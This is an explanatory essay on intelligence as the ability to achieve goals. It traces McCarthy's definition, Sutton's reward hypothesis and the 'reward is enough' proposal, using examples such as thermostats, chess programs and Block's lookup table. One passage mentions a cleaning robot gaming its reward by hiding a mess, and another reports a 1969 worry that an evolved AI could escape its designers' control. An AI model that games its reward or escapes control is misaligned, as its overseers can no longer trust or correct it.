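# Intelligence as the computational ability to achieve goals, from McCarthy to "reward is enough"

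## Agents, goals, reward and the four claims at issue

One long-standing line of thought in artificial intelligence (AI) research identifies intelligence with the ability to achieve goals. John McCarthy, a computer scientist at Stanford University and one of the founders of the field, defined intelligence as the computational part of that ability. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI concerned with learning from reward, later proposed that every goal comes down to maximising the total of a single number, the reward. *Reward is enough* (2021), by Silver, Singh and colleagues including Sutton, went further, proposing that maximising reward is enough to bring about perception, language, social skill and the other abilities that people count as intelligence. People still disagree about whether that proposal is a truism, a mistake or a matter for experiment, in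 good part because they use the same few words for different things.

### The loop of observation, action and reward

Reinforcement learning divides the world into an agent, a system that receives observations and chooses actions, and an environment, which is everything else. At each step the agent receives an observation and chooses an action. The action affects the environment, and the agent then receives a new observation and a reward, a single number that measures progress towards a goal at that moment.

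A robot vacuum cleaner's observations, for example, are readings from a camera, a bump sensor and a battery gauge. Its actions are commands to the wheels and the brush. Its reward at each step might be the grams of dust it picks up, with a large negative number if the battery runs flat in the middle of the room.

Silver and colleagues count only the decision-making part of a system as the agent, so the body, if there is one, belongs to the environment. The vacuum cleaner's agent is its control program, and its wheels are part of the environment, like the carpet. An animal's muscles and eyes are also outside the agent. So is the source of reward, even when it is inside the skull, because the reward sets the agent's task and the agent cannot rewrite it at will. By contrast, a diagram in Murphy's (2024) book-length overview, *Reinforcement Learning*, shows the agent computing its own reward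 by comparing its internal state with an internal goal, but the arithmetic of reward is the same under either convention.

An agent's history is the record of all its observations and actions so far. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action for each situation or history, such as "if the battery is below a tenth, go to the dock; otherwise head for the nearest unswept floor". Some policies are partly random and give probabilities for several actions. A reward function assigns reward to situations, actions or histories. Silver and colleagues write the agent as a function $A_t = \alpha(H_t)$, in which the action at time $t$ depends on the history up to $t$. They also stress that the agent has limited memory and works in real time. For example, a lion may attack while an animal is still deciding whether to run.

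Researchers often replace the full history with a state, a summary that keeps whatever matters for the future. A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action. A reward equal to the grams of dust a robot has just picked up is Markov. A bonus for entering the kitchen only after finishing the hall depends on earlier events, so it is Markov only if the state records which rooms are done. What the state includes therefore matters a good deal to which goals a Markov reward can express.

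### Return and discounting

An agent that took the largest immediate reward at every step would often do badly. The vacuum cleaner gets no reward on the way to its dock, but if it never went there to recharge, it would soon stop getting any. The agent should therefore maximise its return, which is the total reward over time.

For a task with a natural end, such as a game of chess, the return can be a plain sum. For a task that goes on indefinitely the plain sum can grow without limit, and then it no longer separates good policies from mediocre ones: a robot that earns 1 at every step and a robot that earns 2 at every step both have an infinite total. One remedy is to take the average reward per step. Another is discounting, which gives later rewards less weight. The discount, written $\gamma$, is a number between 0 and 1, and each further step of delay multiplies a reward by it:

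$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \gamma^3 R_4 + \cdots$$

Suppose the discount is 0.9 and the agent has two options. It can get a reward of 0.5 at the first step and nothing afterwards, or nothing at the first two steps and a reward of 1 at the third. The first option has a return of 0.5 and the second has a return of 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81, so waiting is better. With a discount of 0.7, the delayed reward would be worth only 0.49, and the agent should take the 0.5. It should also take the 0.5 if the discount is 0.9 but the reward of 1 comes at the eighth step, because that reward would be worth about 0.48 now. Discounting also makes infinite totals finite. With a discount of 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a return of 10.

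Most environments involve chance, so the same policy can lead to different returns. The usual aim is to maximize the expected return, which is the average of the possible returns weighted by their probabilities. A policy that yields a return of 10 half the time and 0 otherwise has an expected return of 5, so it beats a policy that yields 4 every time. Someone who prefers the certain 4 would have to build that preference into the rewards.

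In these terms a complete task has three ingredients: an environment, a reward signal, and a way of adding the rewards up.

### Reinforcement learning as a problem and as a method

The name "reinforcement learning" refers to two distinct things, a problem and a method for solving it. The problem is to find behaviour that maximises expected return, given an environment and a reward. The method is to try actions, see how much reward follows, and do more of what led to more reward. Nobody tells the agent which action was right, so it must sometimes pass up an action it knows to be good in order to test one it does not know.

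Silver and colleagues compare the ambiguity of "reinforcement learning" with that of "mountain climbing", which can mean the task of getting up a peak, the ropes and pitons that climbers use, or the pastime as a whole. Their background section treats reinforcement learning as the problem, whereas Murphy opens by defining it as a class of methods for sequential decision making. Neither usage is wrong, but "reinforcement learning is sufficient for intelligence" means something different under each.

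The problem of maximising reward can easily be solved without the method of learning by trial and error. Noughts and crosses has so few positions that a programmer can compute the best move in each of them in advance. The resulting program gets the highest possible return against perfect opposition (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) without learning anything. Natural selection is a less clear case. Silver and colleagues allow that it can be viewed as maximising reproductive success, through mutation and recombination across a population rather than an individual's trial and error. It is just as common to use the method without solving the problem. For example, a program can learn by trial and error for a week and settle on a poor strategy.

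### Four claims

McCarthy defined the word "intelligence" in *What is artificial intelligence?* (2007), a question-and-answer article for lay readers that later authors cite in a 1998 version: "Intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world." He added that people, many animals and some machines have it in varying kinds and degrees. The definition requires neither reward nor learning, so a hand-coded chess program that plays no better after a thousand games than after one still has some intelligence in this sense.

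The reward hypothesis is that whatever people mean by a goal or purpose can be treated, without loss, as maximizing the expected total of some numerical reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021) credits it to Sutton in 2004 and to Michael Littman, another reinforcement learning researcher, in 2017. Read strictly, the hypothesis is that a suitable reward exists for every goal, not that it is easy to find. *Agent-centric learning* (2025) mentions the familiar worry about a cleaning robot that hides a mess instead of collecting it, because the reward its designers chose did not distinguish the two. That reward failed, but a better one might have captured what the designers wanted. Whether a better one must exist depends on conditions that the goal has to meet, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) sets out to specify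 in full.

The reward-is-enough hypothesis takes the reward as given and concerns the abilities that come with maximising it. Silver and colleagues propose that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as means by which an agent maximises reward from its environment. A squirrel, for instance, presumably needs perception, memory and planning to keep its hunger down through the winter. In a footnote, they warn against confusing this with the reward hypothesis. They also concede that, in principle, one can produce any behaviour with a reward designed for it. A system rewarded for each object it identifies correctly, for example, maximises its reward by recognising objects. Their hypothesis is much stronger than this, because it proposes that such abilities arise in the service of some other reward, one that nobody chose with those abilities in mind.

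In the learning conjecture, Silver and colleagues expect that powerful agents which learn by trial and error to maximise reward will become generally intelligent in practice when placed in complex environments. They offer no theoretical guarantee of how much experience this would take, and they grant that one could construct artificial environments in which learning fails. Their main hypothesis, that reward is enough, is agnostic about how the agent works, so it concerns reinforcement learning as a problem, while the learning conjecture concerns it as a method.

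None of these claims implies any of the others. Someone can accept McCarthy's definition but reject the reward hypothesis because they think some goals are too complex to express as a single number. Intelligence would then include the ability to achieve goals that no reward captures. Someone who rejects McCarthy's definition because they think intelligence is a matter of understanding can still accept the reward hypothesis, since it does not mention intelligence.

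The two claims about reward are also independent. Even if every goal can be expressed as a reward, each reward might require only a narrow skill, so a designer who wanted language would have to reward language, and one who wanted social skill would have to reward that separately. The reward hypothesis would then be true and the reward-is-enough hypothesis false. Now suppose that a few goals, perhaps some moral ones, can't be expressed as reward. The reward hypothesis would then be false, but a squirrel might still need its whole range of abilities to keep itself fed.

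Maximising reward in a rich world might require general intelligence even if no learner could acquire it by trial and error in a feasible amount of time. Conversely, artificial learners might become generally intelligent even if some intelligent behaviour in people and animals serves no reward. In that case, the conjecture would hold, but the hypothesis would be false because it also covers natural intelligence.

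Bowling and colleagues point out that two of the claims, McCarthy's definition and the reward hypothesis, together imply that solving reinforcement learning would be sufficient for building AI. If intelligence is the computational part of achieving goals, and achieving any goal is maximising some reward, then a system that can maximise whatever reward it receives meets the definition. "Solving" here means solving the problem for all rewards. The argument does not show that pursuing one reward, such as a full stomach or a clean kitchen, produces general intelligence, and it gives no reason to expect trial and error to succeed.

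The literature often conflates these claims. *Agent-centric learning* presents "reward is enough" as based on both the reward hypothesis and McCarthy's view, and restates it as the claim that maximising reward is a sufficient objective for developing general intelligence. That restatement is closer to the learning conjecture than to the separate hypothesis that Silver and colleagues call "reward is enough". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) lists the 2021 proposal among definitions of intelligence, under the heading "Intelligence as Optimizing Rewards", although if it were a definition, no experiment could count against it.

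*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a reply to Silver and colleagues, gives a more careful reading. It notes that the wording of the reward-is-enough hypothesis leaves open whether reward is a single number, but that Silver and colleagues' paper defines reward as one. An objection to single numbers therefore applies directly to the reward hypothesis. It applies to the reward-is-enough hypothesis only with a further argument that some of the abilities in question depend on goals that a single number cannot represent.

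Teaching slides from McGill University, also titled *Reward is Enough*, describe the 2021 paper as a thought experiment and suggest that "Interaction + Goals are enough" might be a better title. They also distinguish finding the right reward function from maximising it efficiently, two problems that critics tend to conflate, and describe the second as the challenge for reinforcement learning researchers.

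Conceptual argument and counterexamples can bear on McCarthy's definition, and theorems about which preferences a sum of numbers can represent bear on the reward hypothesis. Simulations, trained AI systems and studies of animals and people can bear on the reward-is-enough hypothesis if they show which abilities agents develop under a given reward. Whether the learning conjecture is true depends on what agents that learn by trial and error achieve in practice.

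## What McCarthy's definition says and leaves open

McCarthy gave his definition in one sentence of an article for lay readers and did not explain its terms. The rest of the article helps clarify them, as do two earlier papers. The first, from 1969, tied intelligence to a model of the world, and the second, from 1979, discussed when people may credit a machine with beliefs and goals. These sources suggest that McCarthy meant something narrower than success at achieving goals, though he never wrote that restriction into the definition.

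### The definition phrase by phrase

The words "computational part" limit intelligence to information processing and exclude height, strength, sharp eyesight, money and luck. For example, a tall woman takes a jar from a high shelf. Her short neighbour wants the same jar, notices a chair in the next room and fetches it to stand on. Both achieve the goal, but only the neighbour's success depends much on computation.

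"Ability" concerns what a system could do. A chess program has the ability to win even when nobody is running it, and a novice who wins one game by luck still lacks that ability. McCarthy puts no restriction on "goals". The goal may be a proof, a meal or a clean floor, and a programmer may have set it. He does not say whether choosing one's goals well is part of intelligence. "In the world" requires results outside the system's own calculations, so a robot that plans a correct route but hits a door on the way has failed. The phrase need not mean the physical world, though. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) had already counted mathematics as an "intellectual world" that an intelligent system should be able to model.

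Later in the article, McCarthy asks whether there is a solid definition of intelligence that does not depend on comparison with humans. He answers "Not yet", because nobody can characterise in general which computational procedures people want to call intelligent. So he did not regard his own definition as finished. It defines intelligence as computational but leaves open which computations qualify.

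McCarthy also held that intelligence involves many mechanisms, only some of which researchers have learned to program. In his account, a program that has a few of them is somewhat intelligent, so "is this machine intelligent?" is not a yes-or-no question.

By 2007 chess programs played at grandmaster level, but McCarthy complained that they substituted huge amounts of computation for understanding. Programs for the East Asian board game Go were still poor. A human player divides a Go position into parts, analyses each and then considers how they interact, and programmers did not know how to build that mechanism. In chess they had been able to do without it because computers were fast.

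Strictly applied, the definition doesn't support this complaint. Suppose two chess programs win equally often against the same opponents, one by examining a billion positions per move and the other by examining a hundred well-chosen ones. They have the same ability to achieve the goal, and since neither relies on a body, all of that ability is computational. McCarthy clearly thought that the program examining fewer positions would have something the other lacked, but his one-sentence definition doesn't account for it.

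### The 1969 definition

In their 1969 paper, McCarthy and Hayes defined intelligence partly by internal structure, such as knowledge of facts. They had first considered a purely behavioural definition, on which a machine is intelligent if it solves problems that require intelligence in humans, or survives in an intellectually demanding environment, but they found this vague. They admitted the risks that introspection might mislead people about their own minds and that some entities might behave intelligently without any such structure.

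By their definition, an entity is intelligent if it has an adequate model of the world, can use that model to answer a wide variety of questions, can get more information when it needs to, and can perform such tasks in the world "as its goals demand and its physical abilities permit". The last clause contains most of McCarthy's later definition, which leaves out the other requirements.

McCarthy and Hayes divided intelligence into an epistemological part, which represents the world so that solutions follow from the facts, and a heuristic part, which finds those solutions and decides what to do. In one example, a monkey is in a room with a box and some bananas hanging out of reach. The epistemological part includes the facts that boxes move when pushed and that climbing on one brings higher things within reach. The heuristic part has to work out that the monkey should push the box under the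 bananas, climb up and reach for them. A program could have the facts and never find this sequence. McCarthy and Hayes also imagined a "Missouri program", named after the "Show Me" state, which would not search for solutions itself. A person would supply a proof that some strategy achieves the goal, and the program would check the proof and act on it.

They also mentioned simulating natural selection, by mutating programs in a demanding environment, as a way to get artificial intelligence without understanding it. They thought this might succeed but called it dangerous, because designers who did not understand how their program's intelligence worked might lose control of it. This objection was practical, and their definition does not rule out an intelligence that arose this way, provided it has a model of the world.

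### Separating the computation from the body

McCarthy described the main scientific work of AI researchers in a 1974 review as studying problem solving independently of how it is realised in animals or humans (quoted in Rapaport, 2022, *Some Definitions of "Artificial Intelligence"*). Chess shows this is feasible, since the rules for choosing a good move are the same for a person and a computer. It is harder to determine how much of an agent's success comes from its computation.

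A hypothetical robot that stacks crates can run either of two planning programs and use either of two arms. The figures here are invented and give the share of attempts that succeed.

| | Strong arm | Weak arm |
|---|---|---|
| Good planner | 90% | 40% |
| Poor planner | 50% | 35% |

Replacing the poor planner with the good one adds 40 percentage points with the strong arm but only 5 with the weak arm, because most of the weak arm's failures are dropped crates, which no plan could have prevented. The programs are the same in both columns, so we can't say how many points good planning adds without naming the arm. The ratio also depends on the arm. The good planner succeeds 1.8 times as often as the poor one with the strong arm and about 1.14 times as often with the weak arm.

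One could average over bodies. The good planner is worth 22.5 points on average if both arms are equally common, and 36.5 if nine arms in ten are strong. But McCarthy's definition does not specify which bodies to include or how to weight them. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's related formal measure of intelligence makes a comparable choice explicit by assigning weights to environments.

Another fix is to score each planner against the best that any planner could do in the same body. Suppose the best possible score is 95% with the strong arm and 42% with the weak one. The good planner then achieves about 95% of what is possible with either arm, which looks like a stable property of the program. But the poor planner's score still depends on the arm. It achieves 53% of what is possible with the strong arm and 83% with the weak one, because the weak arm gives it fewer chances to go wrong.

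The good planner comes out ahead in both columns of this table, but the ranking of planners can also change with the arm. A cautious planner that attempts only low stacks might succeed 60% of the time with the strong arm and 41% with the weak one. It would do better than the good planner with one arm but worse with the other.

McCarthy and Hayes worked on a closely related problem, how to define what a person or machine can do. They treated the world as a set of connected automata, simple machines whose next state depends on their current state and the signals they receive. To find out what one part can do, they imagined disconnecting its output lines and sending any signals along them. The part "can" bring about a result if some sequence of signals would produce it, even if the part would not actually have sent that sequence.

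The answer depends on where one cuts the lines. If the cut is at a man's joints, he can jump over a building, because some sequence of joint motions would carry him over. If the cut is further in, where nerve signals enter the muscles, the limits of his muscles count and he can't make the jump. He can still ride a unicycle, even if he has never tried, because the right nerve signals would keep him upright. A third cut could be made at an imagined inner organ of will that sends decisions to the rest of the brain. The man's knowledge then counts too, so he can't telephone the President on a secret line whose number he doesn't know. McCarthy and Hayes concluded that there is no single best notion of "can", and that people use several, sometimes in one sentence.

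How much of intelligence counts as computation therefore depends on where the cut between the agent and its circumstances is made. Knowing a telephone number is part of the computation if the cut is at the nerves, but part of the given circumstances if the cut is at the will.

McCarthy and Hayes gave a reason to prefer some ways of dividing the world to others. Imagine two Martians watching a meeting, one of whom describes it as several people, and the other as one object made of all the heads and another made of all the bodies. The first Martian can point out that each head interacts more closely with its own body than with the other heads, and will go on doing so after the meeting ends. McCarthy and Hayes supported this with a counting argument. Of all the automata with a given number of states, only a small fraction split into two parts that exchange few signals. An automaton that does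 split this way is therefore very unlikely to split in a second, truly different way, so there is probably an objective reason to prefer the usual division of the world into people and things.

That is a good argument for drawing the line between the planner and the arm at the cable that connects them. Silver and colleagues draw it in much the same place, because they count the body as part of the environment. But a clear line does not settle how to divide the credit between the planner and the body. The line is perfectly clear in the crate robot, and planning is still worth 40 points in one body and 5 in the other.

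McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, came close to conceding this. To ask what would have happened with a different planner and the same arm, one has to change one component of the world and hold the rest fixed. He observed that the world usually does not divide into components that vary independently, and that only approximate theories of it do. In his example, two ski instructors disagree about whether a pupil would have stayed upright if he had bent his knees. They watch a film and agree, because they share a theory of skiing in which knees and weight are separate variables. Their answer is definite within that theory, and "the computational part" is definite in the same way. Engineers who fix the arm, the crates and the floor can say exactly how much better one planner is than another, but they cannot turn the result into an amount of intelligence that the planner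 would keep in any other body.

### The lookup table

Even in a single body, very different computations can be equally successful. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether a machine can pass for a human in typed conversation. In 1956, McCarthy and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, objected that a machine could in principle pass by looking up a stored response to every possible situation, including its history, which would not fit the usual idea of thinking.

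Philosophers mostly know the objection from Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which works it out in full. Block imagines a large team writing down every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's contributions make sense. When a judge types a sentence, a machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its next line. When the judge replies, the machine narrows the list to conversations that begin with all three sentences, and it repeats this after each reply. It will answer sensibly whatever the judge types, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that any wit it shows belongs to the people who wrote the lines.

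The objection also applies to physical action. Block imagines Martians whose eyes work like film cameras and send the brain a series of black-and-white dot pictures. Only finitely many sequences of such pictures are possible in a given time, so a team could in principle store a suitable movement for each one. A robot using this table would stack crates or cross a street as well as a person does. The table is therefore as much a problem for McCarthy's definition as for Turing's test, since the robot could achieve goals in the world through computation of a sort.

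One reply is that no such table could exist. Block himself calculates that if there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful sentences of 20 words, and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, there are 10<sup>1500</sup> possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. He answers that a claim about what intelligence is must hold in every possible case, however impractical. Jack Copeland, who edited and introduced a reprint of Turing's essay, agrees about definitions but argues that Turing was not offering one. On his reading, Turing needed only the claim that whatever passes the test in the actual world thinks, and a machine that cannot be built in the actual world is not a counterexample.

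McCarthy was offering a definition, so he can't use Copeland's defence, at least if the definition has to cover every conceivable case. Some lookup tables are also possible. The perfect noughts-and-crosses player mentioned earlier could store its best move for every position or work it out each time, with identical results.

His talk of mechanisms offers a better reply. If intelligence consists of mechanisms, the table has very few, since it only stores, matches and retrieves. Block says the point of his machine is that it substitutes memory for intelligence. McCarthy made almost the same complaint about chess programs, which he said substitute computation for understanding. He had also rejected behavioural definitions of mental qualities in a note to the 1979 paper. Someone may think you thick-headed but be too polite to show it, he argued, so the thought need not lead to any particular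 behaviour. He added that programmers who want a certain behaviour build certain qualities into a program's structure, knowing that other structures could have produced the same behaviour.

But McCarthy was not consistent about this. Both the 1969 paper and the 2007 article treat passing Turing's test as sufficient for intelligence, which contradicts the 1956 objection. Perhaps he had practical tests in mind and thought the giant table too remote to matter. Either way, the reply from mechanisms is incomplete by his own account, since he had no general way to tell which mechanisms count.

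A natural candidate is efficiency. Block discusses a proposal, which he credits to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion of search, in which each extra step of a task multiplies the work. Block sees a dilemma. If intelligence requires avoiding the explosion altogether, humans may not qualify, because their brains may only postpone it for long enough to be useful. If postponing it is enough, some table-based machine might qualify too.

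*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no condition with a ratio, the logarithm of the number of inputs a system handles divided by the length of its description in bits. A multiplication table from 1 × 1 to 12 × 12 has 144 entries and, at 8 bits each, takes up 1,152 bits. The base-2 logarithm of 144 is about 7.2, so the table scores about 0.006. A multiplication program of the same length that handles any two numbers of up to 100 digits covers about 10<sup>200</sup> pairs and scores about 0.58, nearly a hundred times as much. For a table that covers every 100-word conversation in a 10,000-word vocabulary, the paper gives a score of roughly 10<sup>−400</sup>.

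The ratio captures something McCarthy wanted from chess programs. It also adds to his definition instead of interpreting it, because it is based on the inputs a system handles and not on goals. The multiplication program scores well even though it has no goals. *Representation in large language models* (2025) uses the same kind of table to explain what a lookup system lacks, since one that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12. It then argues that language models are very unlikely to be lookup tables in the cases it considers.

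McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, disputes the intuition that the table is stupid. Suppose researchers write a program that models a human mind well enough to converse for an hour. An automatic tool could then work out the response to every possible input in advance, reducing the program to a table and a routine for searching it. Programmers routinely use tools that speed up programs by computing things ahead of time. McDermott argues that if the original program had thoughts, people should grant the same thoughts to the rewritten one, which differs in that it can run for only an hour. He thinks people go wrong by looking for intelligence in the small search routine instead of the table as a whole.

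This shows that the table need not be repeating the work of clever authors, since no author wrote its lines. But Block's argument does not depend on the table having an author. In a footnote, he maintains that a table produced by cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would be just as elementary. The two philosophers therefore disagree about whether rewriting a program without changing its behaviour can remove its intelligence. McCarthy's remarks on chess put him closer to Block. He would have counted it as a loss if a program that understood a position were replaced by one that reached the same move by brute force.

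*Behaviorism and psychologism* argues in reply that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. If that is right, Block's example gives no reason to examine the inner process. The argument would still not settle small, feasible cases such as noughts and crosses, where a lookup table and a calculation produce the same moves in every possible game.

### Beliefs and goals in a thermostat

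The definition also assumes that we can tell whether a system has goals. McCarthy explains how most fully in the 1979 paper, where his main example is a thermostat that turns the heating on when the room is a degree below the set temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves it alone. He ascribes three beliefs to the thermostat (the room is too cold, the room is too hot, the room is OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes no other beliefs to it, not even one about whether the heating is on. The thermostat also doesn't understand the concept of "too cold", which belongs to the language of the people describing it.

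McCarthy distinguishes between when it is legitimate to ascribe a belief or goal to a machine and when it is useful. It is legitimate when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful when it helps someone understand the machine's structure, predict its behaviour or repair it. He grants that ascribing beliefs to a thermostat is legitimate but hardly useful, because anyone can understand a thermostat without mentioning beliefs. He chose the example for its simplicity, and partly to provoke people who thought it sloppy to talk about machines this way.

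In a passage that Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints, the philosopher John Searle called this his favourite among the exaggerated claims made for computers. He recalled that when he asked McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had, McCarthy listed three. Searle seems to have thought the answer refuted itself. It would have if McCarthy had credited the thermostat with anything like a person's understanding, but he had taken care not to.

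The harder worry is that if thermostats have beliefs, everything does. McCarthy guards against this by setting conditions on the whole collection of beliefs that someone ascribes to a machine. The beliefs should be reasonably consistent, should change sensibly as new observations come in, and should lead to actions that would achieve the ascribed goals if the beliefs were true. The collection should also contain no more beliefs than the behaviour requires, so a stone, which does nothing, gets none. Complexity does not matter much, since a car is more complex than a thermostat, yet it is hard to find beliefs or goals that fit it.

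McCarthy compares the procedure to solving a cryptogram. The solver guesses the cipher and the message together and accepts the guess because the result makes sense. Two different solutions almost never turn up unless the text is very short. A thermostat, like a very short text, is simple enough to allow more than one solution. McCarthy notes that one could equally give it one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be, and he does not claim to know which description is better. With a richer system, such as a program that shares a computer's time among many users, he expects far less choice between descriptions and far more practical benefit from using them. Someone investigating why the program will not run a job might ask whether it "believes" that the user's quota is used up, and could test that without knowing much about its code.

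A fault in McCarthy's own house shows how a system can compute correctly and still miss its goal because of its physical parts. It was too hot upstairs, and he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that the room was too cold, or whether the furnace thermostat was wrong about the water. Neither was wrong. A controller had tried to shut off the hot water, but a valve had stuck. McCarthy remarked that a better system would know whether its actions had succeeded and would adapt when they failed, for example by turning off all the heating until the house cooled. By his definition, that system would be more intelligent, because it would make the house more comfortable with the same pipes and the same broken valve.

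On this account, whether a system has a goal depends partly on whether an observer learns something by describing it as having one. This idea is also central to Sutton's account of having a goal.

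## How Sutton recast goals as reward

Three years before he stated the reward hypothesis, Sutton (2001) complained in *What's Wrong with Artificial Intelligence* that researchers praised systems that worked because of their designers' insight, when the aim should be to hand responsibility for decisions to the system. In an essay on the mind a week later, he called a thermostat "slightly mindlike" because it turns the warmth of a whole house into a tiny movement of metal that switches the furnace on.

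Sutton thought that a mind also needs a purpose, and he borrowed his test for purpose from the psychologist William James. The test is whether a system varies its means to reach a fixed end. An air bubble that rises through water into an upturned jar stays there, but a frog in the same jar tries one thing after another until it finds a way round. A thermostat barely passes, since it can only turn the heating on or off. Because the test is about the system itself, two people watching the same frog should agree on whether it has a purpose, though by 2016 Sutton no longer thought that observers had to agree.

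### The reward hypothesis

Sutton stated the reward hypothesis in 2004, and it comes first in his list of fourteen principles of intelligence based on experience. He later called reward the "modern way to formulate the goal" in an interview for AIhub.

Stating a goal as reward lets us compare agents that only partly achieve it. McCarthy's thermostat has the goal that the room should be OK. Suppose OK means 20 degrees. One thermostat leaves the room at 19 degrees for ten minutes. Another lets it drop to 18 for three minutes and holds it at 20 for the other seven. Neither fully achieves the goal, and the goal doesn't determine which did better. If the reward each minute is minus the number of degrees by which the room is off, the first thermostat's total is −10 and the second's is −6, so the second did better. If the reward is minus the square of that number, the totals are −10 and −12, so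 the first did better. To choose a reward, the owner has to decide how bad a large error is compared with several small ones.

In Sutton's list, the agent receives this number from outside. Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* reports on a 2023 discussion in which Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas applied the same idea to people. Someone who likes pizza can't just decide to dislike it, so the source of the motivation is outside the person's control. Taha also distinguishes reward from pleasure, using the example of an athlete who endures painful training to achieve something later. The example does not quite establish the distinction, because an agent whose only reward was pleasure would also accept some pain now for enough pleasure later. Sutton and Haas disagreed about how reward relates to pleasure and pain.

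The hypothesis is also weaker than it appears. Sutton wrote that goals "can be well thought of" as maximising reward, and explained that "is" in his principles can mean "insight can be gained by thinking of it as". A single goal that fits this description poorly would not refute the claim that the description gives insight. To get a claim that could be proved or disproved, Bowling and colleagues had to replace the phrase with the exact condition that, for any preference, there is a reward and a discount that rank policies in the same order.

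Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter arrived at reward by a similar route in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They began by informally defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To make the definition mathematical, they gave the agent a reward signal and made maximising it the agent's only goal. They allowed that an agent without a goal might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but thought that nobody could observe such intelligence and that it would make no practical difference.

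By 2024 the reward hypothesis was orthodox enough for researchers in the field to call it a dogma. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) list it alongside modelling environments rather than agents and treating learning as solving a task rather than adapting. They grant that all three have played an important role in reinforcement learning.

### Goals and observers

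The reward hypothesis specifies what form goals take, but not how to tell which systems have them. Sutton took up that question in a 2016 note, "The Definition of Intelligence". He called McCarthy's definition one of the best and liked that it makes intelligence a matter of degree. A person, a thermostat, a chess program and a corporation all achieve goals in various senses. He thought the definition still needed an explanation of how to tell whether a system really has a goal or only seems to.

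Sutton answered that having a goal is a relationship between a system and an observer, an idea he took from Dennett, who describes it as a "stance" that an observer adopts. A system has a goal, for a given observer, if it is "more usefully understood in terms of outcomes than in terms of mechanisms". A homeowner does best to think of a thermostat as keeping the temperature constant. Someone repairing it has to know which part moves which, so for that person it has no goal. Similarly, a weak chess player does best to assume that the computer is trying to checkmate him. If the program doesn't look many moves ahead, its programmer may predict it better from the code, and may beat it that way. Sutton repeated the argument in a 2020 commentary, *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*.

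McCarthy thought it was legitimate but hardly useful to ascribe a goal to a thermostat. Sutton makes usefulness the only test of whether something has a goal, so if describing the thermostat that way helps nobody, there is no further fact about whether it has one.

Taken literally, this makes intelligence depend on the observer. The thermostat has a little intelligence for its owner but none for its repairer, and a chess program loses its intelligence for anyone who learns how it works. If neuroscientists could predict a woman's actions better from her nerve cells than from her aims, then to them she would have no goals and therefore no intelligence.

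Less depends on the observer than these cases suggest. Once the owner and the repairer agree to judge the thermostat by how well it holds 20 degrees, they will get the same readings from the same thermometer, and they can agree on how much worse a cruder controller would do with the same furnace. They differ only over whether it helps to describe the thermostat as having that goal. That question also has a factual answer for each of them, because one description predicts better than the other given what that person knows and what job they have to do.

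The repairer is also a less convincing example than the owner, because people who repair things usually need to understand both the outcome and the mechanism. They can't tell that a thermostat is broken unless they know what it is supposed to do. When McCarthy's house overheated, he first asked what each thermostat "believed" about the room or the water, and worked from there to the stuck valve.

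There is also some tension between the observer account and the reward hypothesis, because how a system is built can settle whether it receives a reward but not, by itself, whether it has a goal in Sutton's sense. A reinforcement learning program receives a number, and its programmer can point to the line of code that supplies it. The programmer knows the mechanism and would still say that the program has the goal of maximising that number. A thermostat doesn't add up rewards, though its owner could describe it as if it did. Bowling and colleagues distinguish rewards that an agent could work out from its own observations from rewards that an outside observer supplies. A thermostat with a thermometer and a setting has enough information to work out its own reward, but it never does so.

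### Learning, search and the knowledge people put in

McCarthy never found a general way to say which computational mechanisms count as intelligent. *On the definition of intelligence* (2020) argues that we can define intelligence anyway, without knowing how the brain produces it. Sutton's test for goals goes further by having observers disregard the mechanism.

But he has always cared how a system gets its abilities. "It matters how the system was made", he wrote in 2001, for the practical reason that a system that depends on manual tuning can't grow beyond what a few programmers can hold in their heads. He proposed that an AI system should be able to check its own knowledge. He was criticising projects such as Cyc, a large database of common-sense facts that people enter and maintain by hand. Such a database may contain the statement that birds have wings, but the system can't check whether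 it is true. A robot that recognises chairs by sight has the same problem if only a person can tell it when it is wrong. If it can also try to sit down and measure how well that went, it can correct its own idea of a chair.

McCarthy and Hayes's "Missouri program" would only check a proof and act on it. Sutton wants the machine to also check the facts that the proof starts from. If the box in the monkey's room is nailed to the floor, a proof that starts from "boxes move when pushed" is still valid, but acting on it won't get the monkey any food.

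The two men also drew opposite lessons from chess. McCarthy complained that chess programs substituted computation for understanding. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton recalled that most computer chess researchers were similarly dismayed when a program using massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. They objected that "brute force" was not a general strategy and was not how people played. Sutton thought they had lost, and argued that as computation gets cheaper, methods that can use more of it, above all search and learning, overtake methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. Computer Go followed the same pattern about 20 years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into using human knowledge of the game to avoid search, but Sutton thought this effort proved irrelevant or worse once others combined large-scale search with learning from self-play.

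On brute force, Sutton is more faithful to McCarthy's definition than McCarthy was, because the definition doesn't exclude it. But the success of brute-force programs doesn't answer McCarthy's complaint. He never denied that they could win, and he was asking for a kind of understanding that winning doesn't measure.

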